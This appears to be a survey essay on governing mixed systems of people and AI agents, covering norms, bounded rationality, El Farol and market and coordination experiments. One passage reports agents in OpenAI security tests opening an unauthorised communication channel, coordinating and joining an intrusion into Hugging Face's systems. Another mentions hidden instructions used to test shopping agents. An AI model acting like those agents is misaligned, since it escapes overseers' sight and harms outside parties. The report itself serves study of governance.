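# Governing systems of autonomous software agents and people

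## The systems in question and the argument for governing them

A sociotechnical system is one in which people, organisations and software act on one another through shared technology and rules. Examples include online markets, volunteer-edited encyclopedias, power grids on which households sell as well as buy, and networks of clinics that exchange patient records. A growing part of the software in these systems consists of agents, which choose and carry out actions on someone's behalf without that person approving each step. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Any person or agent that acts in the system is a participant.

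*Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes a scenario in which John, whose clinic is in one country, wants a COVID-19 vaccination near his home in another. He wants it early because he looks after a vulnerable relative. Each country has its own health policy, format for medical records and rules on who may read them. Software agents act for patients and medical staff, a scheduling system assigns time slots, and a robotic arm takes batches of vaccine out of a cold store, after which the doses soon spoil. The eligibility rules may change whenever a new variant appears. Neither health service can give orders to the other, and privacy rules prevent anyone from gathering all the data in one place.

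Computer scientists who study multiagent systems, in which independent programs interact, have long argued that these systems need governance, meaning that someone has to make, apply and revise the rules under which participants interact. Several papers from 2026 extend this argument to agents built on large language models.

### Two definitions

In *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, Singh (2013) defines a sociotechnical system as a cyber-physical system (one that joins computers to physical equipment) with several autonomous stakeholders "whose interests are at best imperfectly aligned". The paper's main example is the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project for studying the oceans. The project was expected to involve thousands of stakeholders and tens of thousands of instruments, most of which it would not own. A schoolteacher near Chesapeake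 Bay may want a sensor's salinity readings for a class while a researcher wants to use the same sensor to study algae, and the sensor's owner decides whom to serve.

This definition covers systems of any size. Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues adopt it in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (2016) and apply it to both the global financial system and neighbourhood power cooperatives. The stakeholders need not be rivals, because people who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it also have imperfectly aligned interests.

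Noriega, Padget and colleagues (2015) list their assumptions in *Towards a Framework for Socio-Cognitive Technical Systems*. They use "agent" for both people and software, but the list below uses "participant" instead.

1. The system consists of a social space and the participants who act in it, with a boundary between inside and outside.
2. The participants have five characteristics:
   - they decide by some internal model that takes account of the others;
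   - they are opaque, in that the system has no access to how they decide;
   - they are mixed, some human and some software;
   - they are heterogeneous, with different ways of deciding, different motives and different principals;
   - they are autonomous and not necessarily competent or benevolent, so they may fail to do what others expect.
3. The social space persists, and changes through the participants' actions or through events that the system causes or admits.
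4. All interaction passes through the system's own technology, and nothing done elsewhere has any effect inside.
5. The system is open: participants enter and leave, and nobody knows in advance who will be active.
6. Regulations, obligations, norms or conventions constrain what participants ought to do.

The two definitions cover much the same systems but differ on actions that bypass the system's technology. Noriega and colleagues do not count such actions as part of the system, whereas Singh holds that participants remain bound by its norms even when they act outside it. Under Singh's definition, a scientist who borrows a dataset and publishes it on an unrelated website has broken the rules, although the observatory could not have prevented it. Much of the difficulty of enforcement comes from such actions.

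The terms "principal" and "agent" come from law. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) quotes the common-law definition, in which a principal agrees that another person will act on the principal's behalf, with power to affect the principal's legal relations and subject to the principal's right of control. With software, it may be unclear who holds that right. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports a proposal to look at who is involved in the agent's actions, who has supervisory power over them and who can control them directly. These tests can point to different parties. For example, a patient may set a booking agent's goal, while a clinic hosts the agent and a vendor can rewrite it. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (2026), by Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, treats principal and agent as a pair and holds the principal accountable for it, more so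 the more autonomous the agent is. This rule concerns who should be accountable and does not settle who actually has control.

Agents also vary widely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade them by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. A script that reorders printer ink and a general-purpose assistant are far apart on these scales.

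### Four cases

A stock exchange meets both definitions. Trading firms seek profits at one another's expense and conceal their strategies, people and programs trade side by side, and one rulebook binds them all. The exchange is only partly open because it decides whom to admit as members, but members come and go and can stay out of the market on any given day. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that trading algorithms that rigidly execute strategies written in advance form a society of the firms, not of the agents. The exchange qualifies either way, because the firms are participants. Their point does suggest looking for the important decisions in the firms rather than in the programs, though it would apply less to trading programs that learn.

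Wikipedia qualifies for different reasons. Its editors say they share an aim but disagree about what articles should contain. Volunteers write bots that revert vandalism or fix broken links, and each bot has an operator who is responsible for it. Editors join and leave as they please. The foundation that runs the servers does not direct the editing, which shows that an organization can own a system's infrastructure without controlling its participants.

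In a factory cell with one owner, robots, conveyors and sensors work beside a few employees. Singh contrasts sociotechnical systems with arrangements like this, in which one organisation owns or controls all the resources. The owner can inspect the robots' programs, change them and switch them off. No machine acts for an outsider, and nothing enters without permission. The employees have interests of their own, but they work under the owner's authority. The cell falls outside the definition, though it would move towards it if, for example, a supplier kept the right to alter the robots' software remotely.

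A team of agents run by one company seems similar to the factory cell. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a research product in which one agent plans an inquiry and creates others to search in parallel, all serving one user's query. Lee and colleagues consider a coding team with a planner, an executor and a reviewer. They conclude that such agents have no objectives of their own, so the whole team is the smallest unit that acts independently. Such a team meets neither definition because it has one principal and no free entry.

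It is still a borderline case, because its behaviour does not follow from that of its members. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Either a single agent or a team of a project manager and eight coders did the work, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6 the difference was about one point, and on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all, so capability does not predict the result. Agents in teams tended to keep to their assigned pieces even when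 they saw harm in the work as a whole. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that, on average across twelve tasks, teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on the developer's ethical standards.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that the remedy that worked most reliably was to appoint one coder as safety lead, with power to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification. Only someone with authority over the whole team can impose this, and while a company has that authority over its own agents, no one has it over all the traders on an exchange.

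A team's actions may also affect others besides its owner. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal security tests found an unauthorised way to communicate, began to coordinate, and took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. The agents had one owner, but by then they were acting in a system with at least two, and neither firm had authority over the other.

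### Governance, management, oversight and technical control

Singh distinguishes governance from management, which presumes superiors and subordinates. Governance is how autonomous parties administer their own dealings when none has authority over the others. Scientists who share instruments have usually done this "by phone call", but Singh argues that negotiating case by case cannot keep up when there are many resources and decisions must be made quickly.

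The dissertation *Governing Governance* (2017) contrasts "top-down governance" with control from the bottom up, in which designers program each agent to cooperate. Singh instead uses "governance" for something that happens among peers. The two usages differ on who governs, but in both, governance works on the interaction between participants and leaves their inner workings alone. Defining governance as making, applying and revising the rules of interaction leaves open who does it. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) also distinguishes governance from design done in advance, arguing that in complex settings no constraint can be both inflexible and effective, so participants have to govern one another as they go.

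Oversight means watching what participants do and being able to correct it. Technical control is any restriction on their actions that designers build into software or hardware. Engineers call it regimentation when it makes breaking a rule impossible. *Ethical Online AI Systems through Conscientious Design* (Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes actions that are impossible on an online platform because it has no function for them from actions such as spamming, which are possible but which other participants object to and may punish.

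All four can occur in the vaccination scenario. A head of clinic who assigns nurses to shifts is managing. An official who reviews the scheduling system's bookings and can cancel them exercises oversight. A cold store that opens only for authorised staff is an example of technical control. Governance covers whose eligibility policy applies to a patient who lives in one country and attends a clinic in another, and how the two health services may change that rule.

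### The argument in six steps

The case for norms can be put as five premises and a conclusion. Each comes with the circumstances in which it would be false.

1. *Participants are boundedly rational.* Limits of information, time and computing power affect every decision they make. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, ask how anyone could compute all the consequences of an action. The premise would be false of a system so small and slow that every participant could do just that.

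2. *Participants differ* in how they decide, what they want and for whom they act. This would be false if they were copies of one program with the same instructions and the same principal, or if their differences never affected what they did. The sepsis teams came close to being copies and still did badly, so the argument may not need this premise in every case.

3. *Their interaction can produce bad collective outcomes that none of them intends.* A collective outcome is the result for the whole system of what all participants do together. The premise would be false if good conduct by each participant always added up to a good result for all. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, denies that it does: AI systems that each behave as people intend can still form a harmful collective. Since the premise says only "can", one sound example establishes it. How often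 such outcomes occur, and how bad they are, takes more evidence.

4. *Adaptation makes those outcomes harder to foresee and correct.* An adaptive agent is one whose behaviour changes with experience, context, updates or the behaviour of others. The premise would be false if adapting agents settled into habits that an overseer could learn, or if adaptation repaired faults faster than it created them. Singh counts adaptation as a benefit, as when the owner of an ocean instrument gives researchers priority after an oil spill. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that monitoring may fail when agents act at great speed and scale or in unintuitive ways. A fast agent need not be an adaptive one, however, so evidence about speed does not by itself support the premise.

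5. *Technical control prevents only some of those outcomes.* This would be false if designers could specify every harmful outcome in advance and block it without also blocking too much useful action. A proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI aims at something of the kind. It combines a model of the world, a specification of what is safe and a verifier that checks the system against both. Großmann objects that the guarantee is only as good as the specification and the model.

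6. *So norms with enforcement are also needed.* A norm is a statement of what one participant owes, may do or must not do towards another under given conditions. Enforcement means detecting violations and attaching consequences, or sanctions, to them. The conclusion would be false if norms failed to reduce the outcomes that technical control lets through, or if something cheaper reduced them as well.

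The five premises leave both possibilities open. They establish that technical control leaves a gap, but showing that norms can fill it requires a further premise. Kolt doubts that fines or social disapproval can be applied to an AI agent in the usual way. If Ajmeri and colleagues are right about accountability, the principal should be sanctioned instead, but that helps only where someone can find the principal. It is also possible that nobody needs to design the norms. *Engineering the emergence of norms*, by Haynes, Luck and colleagues, reviews work on norms that arise from the interaction of agents and may encourage cooperation. Singh takes no position on where norms come from, so Singh's argument is compatible with that. But norms that arise unaided need not be good. The agents in Törnberg's account developed shared conventions and a division of labour without anyone's help, and used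 them in the intrusion.

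## Bounded rationality of people and software agents

The first premise is that participants are boundedly rational. Herbert Simon gave this idea its standard form. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) objected to the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows the relevant facts, has stable preferences and can work out which action best satisfies them. Simon wanted a model of choice that fits the information and computing capacity people have. His 1978 Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, lists the ways people fall short of omniscience: they do not know all the alternatives, are uncertain about outside events, and cannot calculate all the consequences.

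Someone with these limits has to search for alternatives and decide when to stop. Simon proposed satisficing, which means setting a standard for what is good enough and taking the first alternative that meets it. The standard, or aspiration level, rises when good alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are not.

Simon's example is a person selling a house, who may have to answer each offer before the next one arrives. In theory, each day has a best acceptance price, equal to what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offer and choosing well from then on. The seller can calculate these prices by working backwards from the last day. Suppose that one offer comes each day for three days, that it is equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and that the seller must accept the last one. The last offer will average $15,000, so on the second day the seller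 should refuse anything lower. Half of the possible second-day offers exceed $15,000, and those average $17,500. A seller who reaches the second day can therefore expect half of $17,500 plus half of $15,000, or $16,250, which is the best acceptance price for the first day. The arithmetic is easy, but it requires the probabilities of all later offers, which real sellers rarely know. Simon expects them to start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as offers come in.

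Bounded rationality can limit even intelligent people who have all the relevant data. Both chess players can see the whole board, but Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. Looking for a good move instead of the best one could cut the lines worth examining to fewer than 100. Strong players face as many variations as weak ones but are better at narrowing them down.

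Bounded rationality can lead people into conflict even when they have no bad motives. In the 1930s Simon studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's aims and did not seem to be competing for power, yet they kept quarrelling over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on supervising play. The textbook economic method was to compare what an extra dollar achieved in each use, but they had no way to measure that. Each therefore judged by a narrower goal. One wanted a green space, and the other wanted a place for children to play with adult help. Simon adds that self-interest can influence which narrower goal people adopt, so bounded rationality and bad motives may be hard to separate in practice.

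In his lecture, Simon described the computational powers of both "men and computers" as limited, but their limits differ. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) describes people as tending to rely on local information and make errors, and machines as faster, more precise and often better informed, but less adaptable.

### The El Farol problem

Some decisions may have no best choice, unlike chess, where a best move exists even if nobody can find it. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, the economist Brian Arthur (1994) imagines 100 people who decide each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 of them go. They cannot consult one another, and they know only how many went in past weeks.

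Suppose all 100 people forecast attendance at the bar in the same way. If the forecast is 60 or fewer, they all go and the forecast is wrong. If it is more than 60, nobody goes and it is wrong again. This is true however they arrive at the forecast, so neither more data nor a faster computer would help. Perfect reasoners would have the same difficulty. If the facts of the problem implied that one should go, all 100 would deduce this and overcrowd the bar. If the facts implied that one should stay at home, the bar would be empty and each person would have been better off going.

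They could instead leave the decision to chance. Arthur concedes that if each person expects a crowd with probability 0.4 and a quiet night with probability 0.6, the result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. On average about 60 people would then come, give or take about five. But in this equilibrium going and staying home are equally attractive, so nobody has a positive reason to keep to those odds, and anyone who suspects that the others are using different odds should do something else. Arthur argues that people cannot count on one another to be perfectly rational, so they have to guess what the others will do while the others are guessing too.

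Arthur then simulated people who each had a handful of simple forecasting rules and acted on whichever had been most accurate so far. If the last five weeks' attendance was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35, the rule "same as last week" predicts 35, so its user goes to the bar, while "same as five weeks ago" predicts 76, so its user stays home. Average attendance settled at 60, although the rules in use never stopped changing. Regular cycles soon disappeared, because people who noticed them acted on them. Limited reasoners can therefore do fairly well as a group. The result depends on their having different rules. If every rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would go every week.

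### Maxims that require all the consequences

*Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* uses bounded rationality to criticise a common approach to machine ethics, that of giving each agent a general moral principle. Chopra and Singh's example is the maxim that any action is permitted if it causes no harm to humans, which they attribute to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on the risks of AI. To apply this maxim, an agent would have to work out every consequence of each action it considers and identify the harmful ones. No agent can work out every consequence, and it is unclear what would count as harm or how a program would compute it.

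The vaccination scenario shows the difficulty. An agent that books an early appointment for John may be taking it from somebody frailer. That depends on who else wants the slot, what their agents do and whether the clinic adds appointments. El Farol is harder, because a hundred agents told not to cause overcrowding would need to forecast attendance, and no forecast that they all share can be right.

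Such maxims can still be useful despite this argument. An agent that cannot compute all the consequences of an action can still look for the likely ones, as a driver checks for cyclists before turning. The maxims can therefore guide an agent, but the agent cannot use them to prove that an action is harmless.

Chopra and Singh propose that agents rely instead on the norms of the system they are in. Driving schools, for example, teach pupils to keep their hands on the wheel and not to use a phone, rather than teaching grand ethical dilemmas. A driver can check compliance with these norms at any moment. Somebody still has to judge whether the norms lead to good results, and Chopra and Singh accept that questionable outcomes can occur even when everyone complies. They propose that stakeholders gather data on outcomes and revise the norms. This spreads the work over many people and a long period,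 whereas under the maxim one agent has to do it before every action. However, the people who review outcomes also have limited time.

### How current agents choose among offers

Agents built on language models show limits much like those Simon described. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which some agents bought for customers and others sold for restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as parking. To the customer, a purchase that met all these requirements was worth twice the items' average price, and any other purchase was worth nothing. The customer's gain was this value minus the price paid. The buying agents had to search for businesses, ask them questions, and choose which proposal to accept and pay for.

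When given the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest total gain possible. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results lowered their performance further. As the list grew from three businesses to a hundred, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses, however many they were shown. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses was not associated with better results.

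Agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and the third hardly ever, so the businesses that answered first had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Bansal and colleagues describe this as satisficing, and it resembles the behavior of Simon's house seller. But the seller has an acceptance price and raises it when good offers come easily, while an agent that takes whatever arrives first may have no standard at all.

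These percentages do not measure how much customers lost, because taking the first of several equally good offers loses them nothing. The fall in customers' gains with longer lists is better evidence of a loss. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the two findings are connected, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor proposal first, but they did not test this separately.

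Two studies from 2026 report similar habits. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, the first offer in a trading session influenced later offers from both buyers and sellers. A seller has to improve on another seller's existing offer, but buyers anchored on that offer even though they had no such constraint. *A Cue's Hidden Price* measured the effect of each marketing cue on shopping agents as the price increase it could offset, and found a strong bias towards whatever came first.

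### Will more capable models remove the limit?

Some of these faults seem to fade as models improve. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models make 3,600 choices among real New York hotels, with each set of options shown in two orders. Five models, all with eight billion parameters or fewer, chose the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 responded to the hotels themselves, and the more capable ones weighed price and quality more consistently. The objection holds for tasks like this one, where a better reasoner can choose better because the options appear side by side and no other guest's booking affects the result.

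Even so, capability did not determine what the models tended to choose. On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Which model chose well depends on what the traveller wanted, and extra computing power cannot supply that information if the traveller has not given it.

Training can also help agents bargain. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller agent that, before training, pursued the buyer whose opening bid was highest by a small margin. It never found out that this buyer had a budget of $25.40 while another had $40.11. After training, it quoted its list price to all three buyers and compared their responses before choosing one. Better models also resist known tricks. In Bansal and colleagues' market, fake awards, invented reviews and instructions hidden in business descriptions had almost no effect on Claude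 Sonnet 4.5. But the researchers had written those tricks in advance, and a fixed rule made the buyers in the bargaining study open with nearly identical low bids. Opponents who were also improving might have changed tactics.

The main reply to the objection is that each agent's problem includes the other agents, and they become more capable too. In *Toolflation* (2026), the buyers were coding agents running on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and ten seller agents competed to sell to them in each market. The sellers spontaneously began optimising their tool descriptions to appeal to AI buyers, which distorted the market. Similarly, an El Farol visitor who gets better at spotting patterns will benefit as long as the others stay the same, but if everyone improves, the patterns disappear. Arthur expected that more intelligent forecasting would not change the results of the simulation.

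Experiments with language models give this reply only partial support. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four agents repeatedly decide whether to draw on a shared resource. With four agents and room for two, the larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents deciding by coin toss would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds, since three or four agents draw on it in 5 of the 16 equally likely combinations. Mori and Johnson attribute the failures to agents reasoning alike and therefore acting together, but they note that the runs differed in more than model size. The large models they used, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer the strongest.

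Some of the results suggest a simpler cause. When all three agents in a group had instructions to be optimistic, they overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds and kept asking for it even though staying out would nearly always have given them a better outcome. They failed to learn from experience, which a more capable model might well correct. A group with instructions to be cautious caused overload in only 25% of rounds, so the wording of the instructions made more difference than the size of the model.

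More information does not reliably help either. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of one small model play six games and varied how many of the others' past moves each copy could see. In the three games where individual and collective interests conflicted, including a version of El Farol, the group tended to do worse as its members saw more of these moves. The result may not hold for stronger models, but it is consistent with Arthur's reasoning.

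The El Farol argument rules out a shared forecast, but capable agents might still do well by agreeing on a rota. If the 100 people form five groups of 20 and three groups go each week, exactly 60 attend and everyone goes three weeks in five. Nobody gains by breaking this arrangement alone, since a 61st visitor would find the bar too crowded. Arthur's problem excludes a rota because the people in it cannot communicate. But communication may not be enough. Takata and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, let 20 agents talk to one another, and according to Mori and Johnson attendance still hovered slightly above the bar's capacity. A rota is a norm that needs no sanctions in this case, but everyone who might turn up has to know about it, including people who arrived that week.

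## Differences and likeness among participants

The second premise of the argument is that participants differ in how they decide, what they want and whom they act for. They also differ in competence and access, which can lead one agent to do better than another that matches it in every other respect. Any of these differences can make a rule or test that worked for one participant fail for another.

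### Four kinds of difference

Participants with different decision methods may respond to the same message in opposite ways. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups of commuters choose between two identical roads in repeated rounds. If n of the N commuters take a road, the trip lasts 20 + 80n/N minutes, so everyone travels for 60 minutes when the group splits evenly. One message named the road that was less crowded in the previous round. A longer version added a warning that many drivers would see this tip and might crowd that road.

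With 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, the warning raised the average trip from 64 to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents used the same road, and most gave reasons that mentioned other drivers switching. At a split of 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95.2 minutes to 26.4 if it alone had switched. Six groups of 20 people received the same warning and averaged 61.8 minutes, so a traffic authority that tested it on people would have found it harmless. Models also differ from one another. The warning lengthened trips by only about 3 minutes with Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), agents discussed a norm under identical conditions, and the share adopting it ranged from almost none with GLM-5 to almost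 all with GPT-5.4.

Goals can differ even when the software is the same. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees in an office market. One employee wanted to come across as nice, since the other traders were colleagues, while another asked for hard bargaining and very low opening offers. A third let the agent spend up to $5 on a present for itself, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. Of these three agents, only the second could sensibly be scored by money saved.

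What counts as a good result for an agent depends on whom it acts for. Every trader in the office market was a Claude model, but a high price still benefited the seller at the buyer's expense. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that Wikipedia bots sometimes revert one another's edits over long periods. These reverts are usually routine maintenance, but they can also reflect a conflict between the bots' owners. A rule against repeated reverts might reduce such conflicts, but it would also stop useful maintenance.

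People may not notice when a less capable agent puts them at a disadvantage. In two of its four parallel markets, Anthropic secretly gave each employee an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Employees still rated the fairness of deals almost equally, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku, on a scale where 4 is neutral. A satisfaction survey can reveal that an agent ignores instructions, but this one did not reveal that Haiku bargained worse. Unequal access raises a similar problem on stock exchanges. Handling orders strictly as they arrive is fair among people of similar speed but favours fast algorithms, and Tsvetkova and colleagues mention efforts to process trades in batches instead.

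Competent agents do not always cooperate, and testing them one at a time would miss this. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), ten copies of a model worked together on tasks where an agent lost nothing by helping. Groups of o3-mini reached 50% of the best possible result, while groups of the more capable o3 reached 17%. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a model can rank highly on standard evaluations and still destabilise cooperation when many such agents interact.

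### Three orders of difference

Tsvetkova and colleagues distinguish three ways in which mixed systems differ from human-only ones. First-order differences arise because machines act differently from people, which affects the system even if nobody knows machines are present. For example, high-frequency trading algorithms tend to react alike to public information, so their trades are more correlated than people's.

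Second-order differences arise because people treat machines differently than they treat other people, and because machines also deal with one another. People cooperate less when they know they are playing with a bot, and they judge machines' mistakes more harshly than people's.

Third-order differences are indirect, in that the presence of machines changes how people behave among themselves, and vice versa. In market experiments, human traders acted more rationally when algorithms were present, which reduced price bubbles.

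Ezaki and colleagues' road experiment shows how such effects combine. They ran 24 groups of 20 commuters, of whom 5, 10 or 15 were agents, and gave everyone the tip and the warning. The agents again avoided the road named in the tip. In all-human groups, people had split almost evenly between the two roads, with 51% of their choices going to the named one. That share rose to 65% with five agents, 83% with ten and 91% with fifteen.

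People did not need to understand the machines to change their behaviour. They knew that some players were AI but not how many, and their average guess was between 63% and 69% whether the true figure was 25%, 50% or 75%. Ezaki and colleagues think the change is consistent with learning from travel times. Because their behaviour changed, a trial with people alone would have led to wrong predictions even about how people would act alongside AI.

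The way people responded kept the average trip to 71 minutes in groups with fifteen agents, compared with about 96 minutes in all-agent groups. But within the mixed groups, people averaged 44 minutes and agents 80. If those agents had been travelling on behalf of clients, the clients would have been worse off for delegating, and the group average would have hidden this.

### Do differences make governance harder?

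These results support the premise in one respect. Someone who makes a rule for a mixed system has to know how each kind of participant responds to it, and how the responses change with the mix. *CoopEval* (2026), which compared mechanisms for sustaining cooperation, supplies another case. Its contract mechanism was the only one that failed to solve the stag hunt for GPT-4o and Qwen-30B. (In a stag hunt everyone does best by cooperating, but cooperating alone is costly.)

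However, mixed groups are not always harder to govern. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes groups that combined five of six model families under an elected manager. All six combinations converged on 99% to 100% cooperation, even though one of the models, Qwen, never cooperated in all-Qwen groups. Four Claude agents could also keep a group with one Qwen agent at 99.5% cooperation. Groups with two defectors and no enforcer could not sustain cooperation. The number of uncooperative agents and whether anyone could punish them mattered more than whether the agents differed.

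Differences can also protect a system. When Wikipedia's main anti-vandalism bot, ClueBot NG, went down, other bots and human editors working with different tools eventually caught up. On the simulated roads, Ezaki and colleagues varied how many of 20 agents got the warning, while the rest received plain travel times. The average trip was 71 minutes when nobody got the warning, 65 when five did and 95 when all did. The warned agents avoided the road that the others favoured, so the two groups partly balanced each other.

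### The shared-server experiment

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that likeness among participants can be the problem. Its experiment simulated two servers and gave sixteen agents one job each to finish before a deadline. Server A had failed and then recovered, but the status report lagged by two rounds and still listed it as unavailable. Server B worked throughout.

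To compare groups fairly, the researchers scripted the early rounds, which left nine agents with unfinished jobs and one decision each. Server A now had room for six jobs and server B for two. The agents received a record showing that A had just served a request and a description of how A could recover. They were told to finish their own jobs, and they could not communicate or see one another's choices.

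If m agents send their jobs to A and b send theirs to B, the number of completed jobs is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

When all nine choose A, the number of jobs completed is min(9, 6) + min(0, 2) = 6, so three jobs fail while B sits unused. If seven choose A and two choose B, the number is min(7, 6) + min(2, 2) = 8. The total is also eight if six choose A and three choose B. At least one job must fail however they choose, because the servers have room for only eight.

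An agent that considers only which server is larger has reason to choose A. But if the other eight also choose A, its chance of success there is six in nine, whereas it would be certain to succeed at B. As at El Farol, a choice that looks good to everyone turns out worse because everyone makes it. Agents that choose independently with the same odds can do better by randomising, and their best policy is to pick A about 74% of the time, which completes 7.40 jobs on average. The average falls short of eight because the number of agents choosing B varies by chance.

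None of the five models reached 7.40. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna sent all or nearly all of their valid requests to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite tended to choose the smaller server and completed 4.88. Telling the agents how many others were competing made no difference for Haiku and did not reliably help Luna.

The researchers then added a number to each agent's prompt without explaining its purpose. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. Both arrangements used the same 24 numbers equally often, so the full set of prompts was identical and only the grouping differed. Each average below comes from 24 groups.

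| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Distinct numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Distinct numbers helped Sol and Gemini a great deal. Haiku ignored them, and Luna's small gain was not statistically significant. Opus did not take part in this comparison. In an earlier test with private numbers, it had refused a third of the requests.

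Sol's agents chose A about equally often whether their numbers were shared (160 times out of 216) or distinct (158 times). But sharing a number made the agents in a group tend to choose alike. Seventeen groups sent every job to A, and the other seven sent most or all of their jobs to B and completed only two to four. In a separate test, Sol never chose B when its private number was below 0.7 and chose it in 44 of 66 cases above that. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026), an earlier study by the same researchers, found that reasoning agents use a similar threshold rule to turn identifiers into decisions.

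Likeness among the agents caused the crowding, but differences between models made it harder to predict how well a remedy would work. Numbers alone had not worked for Haiku, but an explicit rule did. When told to choose B if their number was below 0.22 and A otherwise, Haiku and Sol agents complied every time and completed 7.46 jobs on average. A looser rule, which left agents with higher numbers free to choose, raised Haiku's average from 6.00 to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because too many of Luna's free agents also chose B. The looser rule helped Luna in a later test, where the agents also knew that nine were competing.

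Acting alike is harmless when there is enough capacity or time. Haiku's agents still all chose A when only six jobs were left, or when there was a second round before the deadline, and they lost nothing. The experiment left out communication, which might have let agents divide the work. Engineers already handle a similar problem by adding random delays, so that programs whose requests have failed do not all retry at once.

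### Errors that copies share

The agents in the server experiment were right that A was working and failed only because they all acted on it together. Copies of one model can also make the same errors, which is dangerous when someone treats their agreement as a check. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 15 open models on questions about quantities that can only be estimated. Using thirty copies of a model instead of one reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the copies' errors had been independent and averaged out to zero, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

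Each model has its own typical error on each question. Averaging the answers of several copies removes the scatter around that error but not the error itself. The errors of two copies had a correlation of 0.906 across questions. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent answers, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation. For thirty copies, it gives 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1. Letting the agents debate reduced their disagreement by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged, so their increased agreement did not indicate greater accuracy.

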